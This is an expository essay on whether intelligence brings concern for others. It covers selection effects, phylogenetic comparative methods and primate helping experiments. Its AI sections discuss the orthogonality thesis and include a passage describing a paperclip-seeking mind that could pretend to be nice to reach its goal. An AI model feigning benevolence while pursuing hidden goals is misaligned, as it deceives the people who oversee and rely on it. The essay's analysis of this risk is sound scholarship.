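# Selection effects in inferring the nature of all minds from evolved ones

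## The claim and the minds it is drawn from

People who ask how a very intelligent mind would behave often reason from the animals they know. The cleverest animals, such as apes, dolphins, elephants and crows, mostly live in societies, and humans, the cleverest species, have morality. Intelligence therefore seems to bring concern for others. This conclusion is about minds in general, including any that live on other planets and any that engineers build, but the evidence comes from a handful of lineages on one planet, all products of natural selection. Selection effects may therefore distort the inference. They arise when the process that brings cases to an observer's notice also makes them unlike the cases the observer wants to know about.

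Darwin made an early version of the inference, more careful than most later ones, in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874). He thought it highly probable that any animal with well-marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. He argued that social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy for them and do them small services. With a better memory, an animal that once let hunger override its social instinct will remember doing so and feel dissatisfied, because the hunger has gone and is hard to recall, while the social instinct is still there. Language lets the group express what it wants from each member, and habit strengthens obedience to those wishes.

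Intellect plays a large part in Darwin's account, but it builds on sympathy that the animal already has. The argument gives no reason to expect a conscience in a clever animal that starts without sympathy. Darwin also did not expect every conscience to resemble ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

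Ayala (2010), in *The Difference of Being Human*, makes the stronger claim that ethical behaviour is a necessary consequence of high intelligence, and that natural selection favoured the intelligence, not the ethics. He traces ethical behaviour to the abilities to foresee the consequences of one's actions, make value judgments and choose between courses of action. Ayala quotes Darwin's sentence with the social instincts included, but then paraphrases it as a claim about intellect alone. The omission matters because the abilities on his list explain how an animal could judge an act by its effects on others, but not why it would care about those effects. Ayala himself defines moral behaviour as taking account of others "in a sympathetic way", so he also needs to explain where the sympathy comes from.

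### Intelligence and motive

Here, intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom wanted a word for a mind's effectiveness that left open whether its aims are sensible. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

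A prosocial drive is a motive to benefit others for its own sake. Cooperation that benefits the cooperator does not require one. A shopkeeper who deals honestly to keep her customers may or may not care about them, and an observer who sees only her honesty can't tell. Even help that requires great sacrifice can occur without such a motive, as it does among social insects, which Ayala notes help one another without intending to. Help that brings the helper no benefit would be better evidence of a prosocial drive. *Animal Morality* cites experiments, some of them on rats, in which animals helped others for no direct gain or even at a direct loss, though they may still have benefited later or indirectly.

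In these terms, the inference from animals becomes the linking claim that more intelligent minds, in general, tend to have prosocial drives. Writers on AI usually counter it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom imagines a powerful mind whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He allows small exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

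The main reason to believe the thesis is that the search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an explanatory article on AI alignment, illustrates this with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A mind that wanted paperclips without being paid could use the same reasoning, and could do science or pretend to be nice whenever that led to more paperclips.

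Dung stresses in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the thesis is about goals, not moral knowledge. A superintelligence, an AI vastly superior to humans in intellect, might write the best ethics papers in the world yet have no motive to act on them.

### Necessity, correlation and convergence

Defenders and critics of the linking claim often shift between three versions of different strength. The strongest version, necessity, is that a highly intelligent mind must have prosocial drives. The correlation version is that, among minds that actually come to exist, the more intelligent ones are more likely to have prosocial drives. The convergence version is that as minds become more intelligent, they grow more alike in what they want, and what they come to want includes the good of others.

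*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, defines correlation and convergence for any motive, kind or not, and one can hold without the other. Intelligence might go with kindness from monkeys up to humans and then stop doing so above the human level. Minds might also converge on something other than kindness. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, argues for the second possibility. It predicts that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake will tend to win, which doesn't imply that they will love humans.

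One philosophical argument for necessity, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, does not rely on evidence from animals. Suppose that moral truths exist, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung replies that the last premise, which philosophers call internalism, is a condition on what counts as a moral judgment, not a forecast of behaviour. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

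A single possible mind that is clever and uncaring refutes the claim that clever minds necessarily care. It is compatible with both correlation and convergence, just as a tall man can weigh less than a short one even though tall people tend to weigh more. In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom restricts the thesis to what is logically possible, which he distinguishes from what would be easy to build. Arbital likewise frames it as the claim that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs.

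Arbital argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. That gives 2^1,000,000 chances for at least one mind to have a given property, and a single mind that has it would disprove the claim that none do. This is a fair argument that such a mind is possible, though, as Arbital concedes, it works equally well for any property. But it doesn't show how common such minds are, and neither evolution nor engineering picks from the possible minds at random.

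Some readers take the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, rather than as a claim about which combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* includes the results of two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers only about possibility. The polls can't show how common the confusion is, because the samples were tiny and a stray comment may have influenced the second.

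The serious dispute is over correlation and convergence. Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, so a system that becomes generally intelligent would by default become morally sensitive too. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Dung again objects that if sensitivity to moral considerations amounts to understanding them, a system could have it without being motivated to act on them.

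This matters for AI risk because the argument that a superintelligence might destroy humanity depends on the premise that it could have bad goals. The argument would fail if good goals were guaranteed and would be weaker if they were merely likely, in which case people would have to decide how much caution the remaining risk deserved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks it leaves no room for education to improve people morally. Members of the public seem to link intelligence with good goals without any argument. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), ran nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants. Even where the studies defined intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be more motivated to help others and avoid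 harm, and they trusted it more, which is hazardous if the linking claim is false.

### The sample and its alleged faults

The linking claim is based on a few kinds of animals, mainly primates and especially the great apes. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* adds elephants, whales and dolphins, and certain birds, which independently evolved traits very like those of apes, including altruism, grief and compassion, despite having quite differently organized brains. The birds are mainly crows and parrots. Their ancestors split from those of primates more than 300 million years ago, according to *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, yet various species plan for the future, form abstract concepts and make tools.

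Octopuses and their relatives are much more distantly related. *Time in mind* puts their split from the vertebrates at over 550 million years ago. Cuttlefish nonetheless remember the circumstances in which they learned something, without the hippocampus, the brain structure that mammals use for such memories. Octopuses fit the list less well, since most of them live alone. Science has appeared only once, in one species.

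Some evidence fits the linking claim well. A 2026 review, *Animal empathy reconsidered*, compares the dog family with the crow family and finds that members of both catch one another's emotions and console companions in distress. Sociality goes with cleverness within families too. Pinyon jays live in flocks of up to five hundred, while western scrub-jays live in small family groups. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* reports that pinyon jays do better at transitive inference (working out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C).

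But these results fit a rival explanation at least as well. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes the social intelligence hypothesis, which says that intelligence evolved because of the demands of maintaining bonds, cooperating and anticipating others. If group life made animals both intelligent and kind, then intelligence that arose without group life need not come with kindness.

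Even if that could be settled for animals, critics see three faults in the sample as a guide to minds in general. One is that its members are related. A doctor who tries to find out how common a heart condition is by examining a grandmother, her five children and her eleven grandchildren learns mostly about one family. Chimpanzees and humans may likewise share a trait only because their common ancestor had it.

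The sample may also have been filtered before anyone saw it. Visitors to an old town often decide that people built better houses two centuries ago, forgetting that the bad ones fell down. Similarly, only some kinds of minds may ever get as far as studying minds. If a species has to cooperate to build up science, then whoever studies minds will belong to a cooperative species, whatever intelligent minds are like elsewhere.

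The sample may also come from the wrong population. A million unrelated cars in Britain could confirm that traffic keeps to the left, but the rule would still fail in France. Bostrom draws a similar line between evolved and artificial minds. He would not be surprised if intelligent aliens from a social species showed loyalty to their group and resented free-riders, because they too would have evolved, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any such thing. He could therefore accept everything biologists say about kindness in clever animals and still deny that it tells us much about machines. However, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that a shared origin can count as evidence for either side.

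### Priors, posteriors and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much damage each fault does. The prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. What takes one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is simplest in odds:

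posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, Anna gives the linking claim a prior of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. She then learns that a certain clever species has prosocial drives. She thinks the chance of this is 90% if the linking claim is true and 30% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds become 3 to 3, and her posterior is 50%. A second clever species with such drives, unconnected with the first, would multiply the odds by 3 again and raise her posterior to 75%.

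Suppose the second species is a close cousin of the first and inherited its drives from the same ancestor. Once Anna knows about the first, she should expect to find the drives in the second whether or not the linking claim is true. The likelihood ratio for the second observation is close to 1, so she stays near 50%. A filter can make even the first observation uninformative. If clever species without prosocial drives never came to anyone's notice, that observation was certain on both hypotheses, and Anna should still be at 25%.

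A sample made up only of evolved minds cannot distinguish the hypothesis that intelligence brings prosocial drives in all minds from the hypothesis that it does so only in minds that evolved. Both give the same probability to anything Anna could observe in an animal, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 for every crow, ape and dolphin, however many she studies.

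## Why related species count as fewer observations than they seem

Even a claim about animals alone rests on fewer independent cases than the number of clever species, because related species may share a trait only because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Biologists call this problem phylogenetic non-independence (a phylogeny is a family tree of species).

Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, illustrated the problem with 40 imaginary species in two groups of twenty. The groups' ancestors split long ago, and the species within each group are fairly close relatives. Felsenstein let two traits drift at random along every branch, with neither affecting the other, then fitted an ordinary regression line to the 40 species' trait values. The slope was statistically significant, meaning that a slope that steep would turn up less than one time in twenty if the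 traits were unrelated and the points independent.

Marking the points by group reveals the mistake. They form two clouds, and neither has a significant slope. One ancestor happened to be higher than the other on both traits, and its twenty descendants inherited the difference. A straight line runs through any two points, so the averages of two groups can't show that the traits are correlated. Felsenstein estimated that the number of independent points was closer to 3 than to 40.

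For example, a researcher who tests 40 species and finds that the more intelligent ones are more helpful may have found only that one ancient animal was both more intelligent and more helpful than another.

Neither rank-based tests nor random sampling of species solves the problem. A rank-based test makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, but on Felsenstein's 40 species it still came close to significance. To show why random sampling fails, Felsenstein imagines two species that each give rise to 100 near-copies of themselves. Someone who draws 50 at random from the resulting 200 is still sampling two species without knowing it.

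### Independent contrasts and phylogenetic regression

Felsenstein's solution was to use the differences between related species as data points, instead of the species themselves. Two sister species were identical when their lineages split, so any difference between them arose afterwards. The difference between another pair of sister species arose on other branches. If evolution on separate branches is independent, then the two differences, which Felsenstein called contrasts, are independent too.

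The method needs a model of how traits change. Felsenstein used Brownian motion, in which a trait is as likely to rise as to fall in each short interval, and the variance of its total change grows in proportion to time. In an invented example with four species, A and B diverged a million years ago, as did C and D, and the ancestors of the two pairs diverged five million years ago.

| Species | Intelligence | Helping |
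|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 11 |
| D | 22 | 10 |

The first step is to subtract one sister species' score from the other's on each trait. B scores 2 more than A for intelligence and 1 less for helping. These differences built up over two branches of a million years each, so their variance is proportional to 2, and dividing them by √2 puts them on the same scale as the other differences.

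Next, the researcher replaces A and B in the tree with an estimate of their ancestor. The estimate is the average of the two species' values, weighted towards the species with the shorter branch. Here the branches are equal, so the ancestor gets 11 for intelligence and 4.5 for helping. Because these values are estimates, the researcher also lengthens the ancestor's own branch. For sister branches of length v₁ and v₂, the added length is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂). Here that is half a million years, so the ancestor's branch grows from 4 to 4.5 million years.

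The researcher does the same with C and D and then compares the two ancestors, whose branch lengths add up to 9. With n species, the procedure yields n − 1 contrasts.

| Contrast | Intelligence | Helping | Divided by | Scaled intelligence | Scaled helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 2 | −1 | √2 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| D minus C | 2 | −1 | √2 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Ancestor of C and D minus ancestor of A and B | 10 | 6 | √9 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

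Across the four species, the correlation between intelligence and helping is 0.94. Across the three contrasts it is 0.54, which is far from significant with so few contrasts. This second correlation is measured around zero because the direction of each subtraction is arbitrary. In both pairs of close relatives, the more intelligent species helps less.

Phylogenetic regression reaches the same place by another route. It keeps the species as they are and changes the way the line is fitted. The model is

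Y = Xβ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²V)

where Y holds the helping scores, X holds a column of ones and the intelligence scores, β holds the intercept and slope, and ε holds the errors, the amounts by which species miss the line. Ordinary regression treats the errors as independent. In phylogenetic regression, the matrix V records how much history each pair of species has in common. In the example, A and B travelled together for four of their five million years, so their entry is 4, while A and C have an entry of 0. The best estimate is then

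β̂ = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹Y

The V⁻¹ terms discount the information a species shares with its relatives. Garland and Ives (2000), in *Using the Past to Predict the Present*, showed that this regression method is functionally identical to independent contrasts, but regression is easier to adapt. In Pagel's lambda model, one of several that *Leveraging Comparative Phylogenetics for Evolutionary Medicine* compares, the researcher multiplies the entries in V for pairs of different species by a number λ, set partly from the data. When λ is 1 the model is Brownian motion, and when λ is 0 ancestry has no effect.

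Correcting for relatedness is not always necessary. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, point out that ordinary regression requires the errors to be independent, not the species. If related monkey species are alike in helpfulness only because they are alike in intelligence, the errors in a regression of helpfulness on intelligence may be independent, and ordinary regression is fine. But checking this usually takes a phylogenetic analysis.

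### How many observations a family is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, worked it out for the estimation of an average. Bartoszek (2015), in *Phylogenetic effective sample size*, gives her formula as

n_e = 1ᵀR⁻¹1

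R is the matrix of correlations between species, and each 1 is a column of ones, so the formula gives the sum of all the entries in the inverse of R. If no species resembles any other, R has ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the sum is n.

Suppose instead that every pair of species has the same correlation, ρ. Each row of R then adds up to 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Multiplying R by a column of ones therefore gives a column in which every entry is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and multiplying R⁻¹ by a column of ones gives one in which every entry is 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). There are n of these to add up, so

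n_e = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose two unrelated families have ten species each, with a correlation of 0.9 between species in the same family. Each family counts as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9) = 10/9.1, or about 1.1 independent species. Because the families are unrelated, their values add, so all twenty species count as about 2.2.

Treating related species as unconnected can greatly overstate the evidence for an argument. Anna began with odds of 1 to 3 on the linking claim and tripled them for each unconnected clever species with prosocial drives. If she treated these twenty species as unconnected, she would triple her odds twenty times and reach more than a billion to one. If she counted them as 2.2 unconnected species, she would reach a little under 4 to 1. This conversion is rough, since the formula is about averages and Anna is counting species that have a trait, but it shows the scale of the error.

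Real evolutionary trees show the same shrinkage. Ané calculated that 25 plant species were worth 5.54 independent ones for estimating the flower size of their common ancestor, so the margin of error is more than twice as wide as it would be if all 25 were independent. For a tree of 49 mammals, the equivalent number was 6.11.

Bartoszek objects that the formula measures only how much information a sample gives about an average. He proposes another measure, based on the share of each species' variation that can't be predicted from the other species. If v is the sum of those shares, the effective sample size is 1 + v(n − 1)/n. By this measure, the two families of ten count as about 3.1 species, which is more than the first formula gives but still far fewer than twenty.

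Adding species doesn't help much, because the formula has a ceiling. Think of each species' score as the true average, plus a deviation common to the whole group, plus a deviation of its own. If the variance of a score is σ², the common part contributes ρσ² and the individual part (1 − ρ)σ². The group's average then has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding species shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective sample size, which therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten species count as 1.8 independent ones, a hundred count as 1.98, and a million still count as fewer than two.

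Ané proves a similar limit for trees of any shape under Brownian motion. If k branches leave the root, the shortest has length t, and the whole tree has height T, then n_e is at most kT/t. The living species together can't reveal more about the root than the k early lineages would have if someone had measured them. If two lineages leave the root and each lasts half the age of the tree before dividing again, n_e is at most four. Choosing species well helps more than collecting many. In both of Ané's trees, 15 carefully chosen species gave almost all the available information.

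All animals descend from a common ancestor, and all known life from an earlier one. Suppose minds across the universe vary in kindness, with half of the variation between separate histories of life and half between species within each history. Two species from Earth would then have a correlation of 0.5, and all the animals on Earth together would be worth less than two independent cases for estimating the kindness of the average mind. Nobody knows the real split, and no study of Earth's animals can reveal it, because measuring how much histories differ requires at least two of them.

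Anna also could not learn from studying animals whether the link holds for minds that did not evolve. Regression has the same limit. When a factor has the same value for every species, such as being a product of natural selection, regression cannot separate its effect from the intercept and so cannot estimate it.

However, the ceiling applies to averages, and the linking claim is partly about a slope. Ané also shows that when two traits both evolve by Brownian motion, the estimate of how one changes with the other keeps improving as species are added, with a variance that falls roughly as 1/n. Each pair of sister species gives new evidence about whether the cleverer species is also kinder, even if their ancestor's intelligence and kindness are unknown. A large enough study could therefore establish that kindness rises with intelligence among animals, but not whether the rise depends on something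 all animals share.

### When one event looks like many

Even among animals, the number of times the traits have changed limits the strength of the evidence for a slope. Bartoszek notes that for a trait that species either have or lack, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of independent evolutionary changes, however many species the researcher counts.

Related species count as fewer observations than they seem because several traits can change on a single branch of the evolutionary tree. An ancestral ape, for example, might have become cleverer and more helpful at about the same time as its childhood grew longer and its groups grew larger. The helpfulness could have come from intelligence, long childhoods or large groups, or the changes might have coincided by chance. Studying all of that ape's descendants wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they inherited all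 of these traits together. If intelligence evolved again in a lineage with short childhoods, and helpfulness followed again, long childhoods would become a much less likely explanation. Crows evolved their intelligence separately from apes, so they are better evidence of whether intelligence leads to helpfulness than another species of ape would be.

The standard corrections for shared ancestry often fail to solve this problem. Maddison and FitzJohn showed this in 2015 for traits that are either present or absent. *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters* (Boyko and Beaulieu, 2022) illustrates the failure with fur and middle ear bones, which can both be treated as traits that arose once, in the ancestry of mammals. Thousands of species now have both traits and thousands have neither, but the pattern may come from one stretch of evolutionary history. Maddison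 and FitzJohn called this "Darwin's scenario".

Pagel's 1994 test, the most widely used for such traits, compares a model in which each trait evolves independently with one in which the state of one trait affects changes in the other. Boyko and Beaulieu simulated 100 family trees of 100 species each and gave both traits to every species in one large group and to no others. The test never favoured independence, and the model in which the traits affect each other received 92.5% of the statistical support on average.

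Uyeda and colleagues found the same weakness in contrasts and phylogenetic regression. They took Felsenstein's two groups and added a sudden jump in both traits on the branch leading to one of them. The jumps in the two traits were uncorrelated, as was the rest of the evolution, yet the bigger the jump, the more often the corrected methods gave a significant result. Very large jumps are improbable under Brownian motion, so a single contrast that contains one can dominate the analysis. In the example of the four invented species, the positive correlation comes entirely from the one deep contrast, although both pairs of close relatives are evidence against it.

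The corrections do sometimes work. *Predicting Functional Gene Links from Phylogenetic-Statistical Analyses of Whole Genomes* describes two genes whose presence across 15 species looked strongly linked when the researchers ignored the evolutionary tree (p = 0.0014). The link was no longer significant when they accounted for the tree (p = 0.13), because one group of yeasts had probably gained both genes in a single event and passed them on.

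A large single event also doesn't mean that a hypothesis is false. Uyeda and colleagues reanalyzed a study of 22 lizard species, which had concluded that how lizards escape predators shapes the make-up of their muscles. Much of the support came from the horned lizards, an unusual group. When Uyeda and colleagues allowed for a separate shift in that group, the escape hypothesis still explained part of the pattern, but the evidence for it was weaker than it had seemed.

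### Proposed remedies

The simplest protection is to compare only pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two bats and two deer, as Felsenstein suggested, crediting a student he could never identify. The researcher checks whether the species in each pair that scores higher on one trait also scores higher on the other. If the traits were unconnected, six pairs would all agree in direction only about 3% of the time. Each pair counts once however large the difference, so one dramatic event can't dominate the result. The pinyon jay and the western scrub-jay make a suitable pair for testing whether sociality and cleverness are connected, but they are only one pair. Felsenstein admitted that the method discards at least half of the data. It also needs relatives that differ in intelligence.

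Uyeda and colleagues recommend testing a causal hypothesis against an explicit rival in which one-off events explain the pattern. If intelligence makes animals more helpful, the more intelligent species within each group should tend to help more. If a single event caused the difference between two groups, a species' intelligence shouldn't help predict its helpfulness once its group is known.

Boyko and Beaulieu blame the false correlations on the choice of models. The usual independent model assumes that traits change at the same rate all over the tree, so any group that evolves in an unusual way counts as evidence for a correlation. They used an independent model that lets the rate vary for unobserved reasons. In one set of simulations, with a few exceptional species both inside and outside the main group, the correlated model was favoured by about 11 to 1 over the usual independent model,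 but the more flexible one was favoured over it by more than 4 to 1. The improvement was smaller in other cases, and in the original version of Darwin's scenario they needed a further simplified model to overturn the false correlation. They also concede that such data can't show whether fur evolved because of the ear bones or the other way round.

The most recent proposal adapts an approach from genetics, where ancestry causes a similar problem. In *Characterizing and mitigating confounding by unreplicated evolutionary events in phylogenetic regression*, Wang, Edge and colleagues (2025) keep the usual matrix of shared history and add its leading eigenvectors as predictors. Each eigenvector gives every species a score, and together these scores capture the main divisions in the tree. In Felsenstein's example, they would separate the two groups, so the difference between the groups would no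 longer count towards the slope. Wang and colleagues use mathematics and simulations to work out when this succeeds.

If a trait evolved only once, none of these methods can add a second independent event. At best, they keep a researcher from counting that one event as forty separate events.

### How much evidence survives

A defender of the linking claim can accept all of this and reply that related species still provide some evidence. Two families that count as 2.2 independent species provide more evidence than one species, and even species whose common ancestor is very old can be compared. In *The influence of body size and net diversification rate on molecular evolution*, Fontanillas, Welch and colleagues (2007) compared groups as distant as whole animal phyla, the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom. They chose comparisons so that no two relied on the same stretch of evolution,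 and found that mitochondrial genes tended to change more slowly in larger-bodied groups. Although all these animals are related, the researchers could test the connection because body size had changed many times.

Kinship can even help biologists predict traits. *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data* (2025) discusses estimating a species' unknown traits from its relatives as well as from its other traits. Biologists have used this method to estimate how much time extinct relatives of humans spent feeding. They could also use it to make a reasonable guess about helping behavior in an untested monkey species. But the method requires knowing where a species belongs on the evolutionary tree, so it can't help in this way with a mind that has no place there.

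Ancestry also matters less for traits that evolve quickly. Felsenstein made an exception for traits that respond almost immediately to present conditions, because they retain nothing of the ancestor's state. Biologists often model this with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which selection pulls a trait towards an optimum. The correlation between two species then falls as e^(−αd), where α is the strength of the pull and d is the total branch length between them.

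Suppose that ten species split from a common ancestor five million years ago, so that ten million years of evolution separate any two. If the correlation between two species halves with every million years of separation, it is now about 0.001, and the ten species count as 9.9 independent ones. If it halves every 50 million years, it is now 0.87, and the ten count as only 1.1.

Traits vary in how much ancestry shapes them. In *Assessing the Goodness of Fit of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, Jhwueng (2013) fitted five models to 122 published traits. Brownian motion fit best for 67 of them, but for 36 the best model gave ancestry no role. Each of these data sets covered a single order, such as bats, so ancestry might still matter in comparisons between orders. Jhwueng also found that correlations between traits were similar whichever model he used. This is mildly reassuring, but a one-off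 event can mislead both ordinary and corrected regression, so agreement between methods doesn't rule one out.

Researchers need to measure whether intelligence and helpfulness evolve quickly, rather than assume it. If they do, the number of species is a fairer guide to the amount of evidence, and the defender is in a stronger position. But when Felsenstein made this exception for fast-evolving traits, he also warned that two traits that both respond quickly to their surroundings may be correlated only because the same surroundings favour both. Group life could produce such a correlation between intelligence and helpfulness, however many times they had evolved.

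## Experiments on helping in primates and birds

If intelligence brings prosocial drives with it, then among the animals people can study, members of more intelligent species should help one another more. This is hard to check because researchers usually test each species differently, and seemingly trivial changes to an experiment can alter how helpful an animal appears. To avoid this problem, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave 24 groups of primates from 15 species the same test of proactive helping, which is help that nobody has asked for.

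### The group service test

The apparatus was a board on sloping rails outside the animals' cage. An animal could pull the board up to the wire mesh by a handle, but the board slid away as soon as the animal let go. The food lay more than two arms' lengths from the handle, so the animal at the handle could never get it. A companion could take the food if the first animal held on long enough. Each group took the test together in familiar surroundings, and its members were free to feed one another or do nothing.

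Burkart and colleagues first taught the animals to use the handle by letting them pull in food and eat it themselves. Each test session then had 70 trials with the food out of the puller's reach and 14 with food near the handle, to check that the animals were still interested. Control sessions, in which the far bowl was empty, showed whether an animal simply liked playing with the handle. Groups that kept delivering food also had a control in which they could see the food, but a barrier or a change in the board's position stopped anyone from taking it. An animal that pulled only because it couldn't resist the sight of food should have kept pulling. Even small-brained monkeys can pass these controls, so a low score more likely reflects low motivation than poor understanding.

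A group's score was the percentage of trials, in the last two test sessions, in which food reached a companion. A delivery counted only if the animal responsible pulled significantly more often in test sessions than in control sessions.

The sample included two species of lemur, seven of New World monkey, two of Old World monkey and four of ape, including humans. The humans were 21 kindergarten children in Zurich, aged four to seven, whereas most of the other primates were adults. The researchers tested the children with no teacher present, but adults had already spent several years telling them to share.

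### Brain size against shared care

Burkart and colleagues compared eight possible predictors of a species' score. They used brain size as a proxy for cognitive ability, because it correlates closely with performance on cognitive tests in non-human primates, and fission–fusion living, in which groups keep splitting and merging, as a proxy for self-control. To measure social tolerance, they handed out 35 treats one at a time and recorded how evenly the group members shared them. The best predictor was allomaternal care, care of the young by individuals other than the mother.

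The researchers fitted a phylogenetic regression for each predictor and compared the fits by AICc, the Akaike information criterion corrected for small samples:

AICc = 2k − 2 ln L + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of species. A lower score is better. The table shows how far each predictor's score is above the best score.

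| Predictor | Without humans | With humans |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Fission–fusion living | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

When two models estimate the same number of quantities, the penalties cancel, and a difference of Δ means that the data are e^(Δ/2) times as probable under the better model. The data are about 21,000 times as probable under the allomaternal care model as under the brain size model when humans are excluded, and about 2.3 million times as probable when they are included.

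Among the non-human primates, brain size had a weak negative effect, with larger-brained species delivering less food. The effect disappeared when the researchers put brain size and allomaternal care in the same model, so it probably arose because the monkeys that share care most happen to have small brains. When the researchers added humans, who have large brains and helped a great deal, brain size predicted helping no better than cooperative hunting, which had no detectable effect. The results show no sign that intelligence increases helping, though fifteen species are too few to rule out a modest effect.

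Pair bonds came second, so the researchers checked whether mates were mostly feeding each other. Common marmoset mates fed each other less often than expected by chance. Lion tamarin mates did so more often than expected, but when the researchers removed the breeding female, the rest of the group still delivered food in 90% of trials, down from 98.6%.

### One family of monkeys

Those likelihood ratios rest on few independent events, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the 14 non-human species and 7 of the 21 non-human groups were marmosets or tamarins, which form a single family, the callitrichids. Callitrichids are cooperative breeders, meaning that group members help raise young that are not their own. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* (Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues, 2020) notes that callitrichids and humans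 are the only cooperative breeders among primates.

Without humans, then, the cooperative breeders in the sample are all related species that represent one origin of cooperative breeding, so the sample has the same weakness as the example of fur and middle ear bones in mammals. The other species still add some information, because allomaternal care is a matter of degree and includes care by fathers.

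Shared care evolved separately in humans, and Burkart and colleagues used them as a check. They fitted the regression line to the other primates and found that children fell 0.85 standard deviations from it, an unremarkable distance. The prediction could have failed, since chimpanzees, our closest relatives along with bonobos, delivered little food. But humans differ from chimpanzees in so many ways that large brains would explain human helpfulness, taken alone, equally well. The callitrichids count against that explanation because they share care as humans do but have small brains. The two origins are therefore better evidence that helping doesn't require a large brain than that shared care causes helping.

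Comparisons within a species avoid the problem of ancestry, and *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* describes one in common marmosets. Female helpers have a more ambivalent role in infant care than male helpers. Groups with a higher proportion of male helpers delivered more food, as the hypothesis predicts. Experience rearing infants was associated with more helping in males and, if anything, less in females. These results strengthen the link between care and helping, but only within the same family of monkeys.

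### Apes that gave little and apes that gave more

Chimpanzees delivered food in about 12% of trials in the 2014 experiment. They had also done badly in the prosocial choice test, in which an animal chooses between a tray that feeds only itself and one that also feeds a partner. The animal loses nothing by helping, yet in most of these experiments chimpanzees chose the generous tray no more often when a partner was there to benefit than when there was none.

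Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, found bonobos even less helpful, despite their gentler reputation. They gave both tests to a group of 13 at a Belgian zoo. In the choice test, the bonobos picked the generous tray 53% of the time when a companion could get the food and 49% when a panel blocked the companion's access. They probably understood this test, because each had first shown that it preferred the generous tray when it could eat from both sides. In the group service test, they delivered food in 8 of 350 trials, each time by an adolescent or one of two juveniles. Verspeek and colleagues suggest that adults may have disliked working for a companion's reward while getting nothing themselves.

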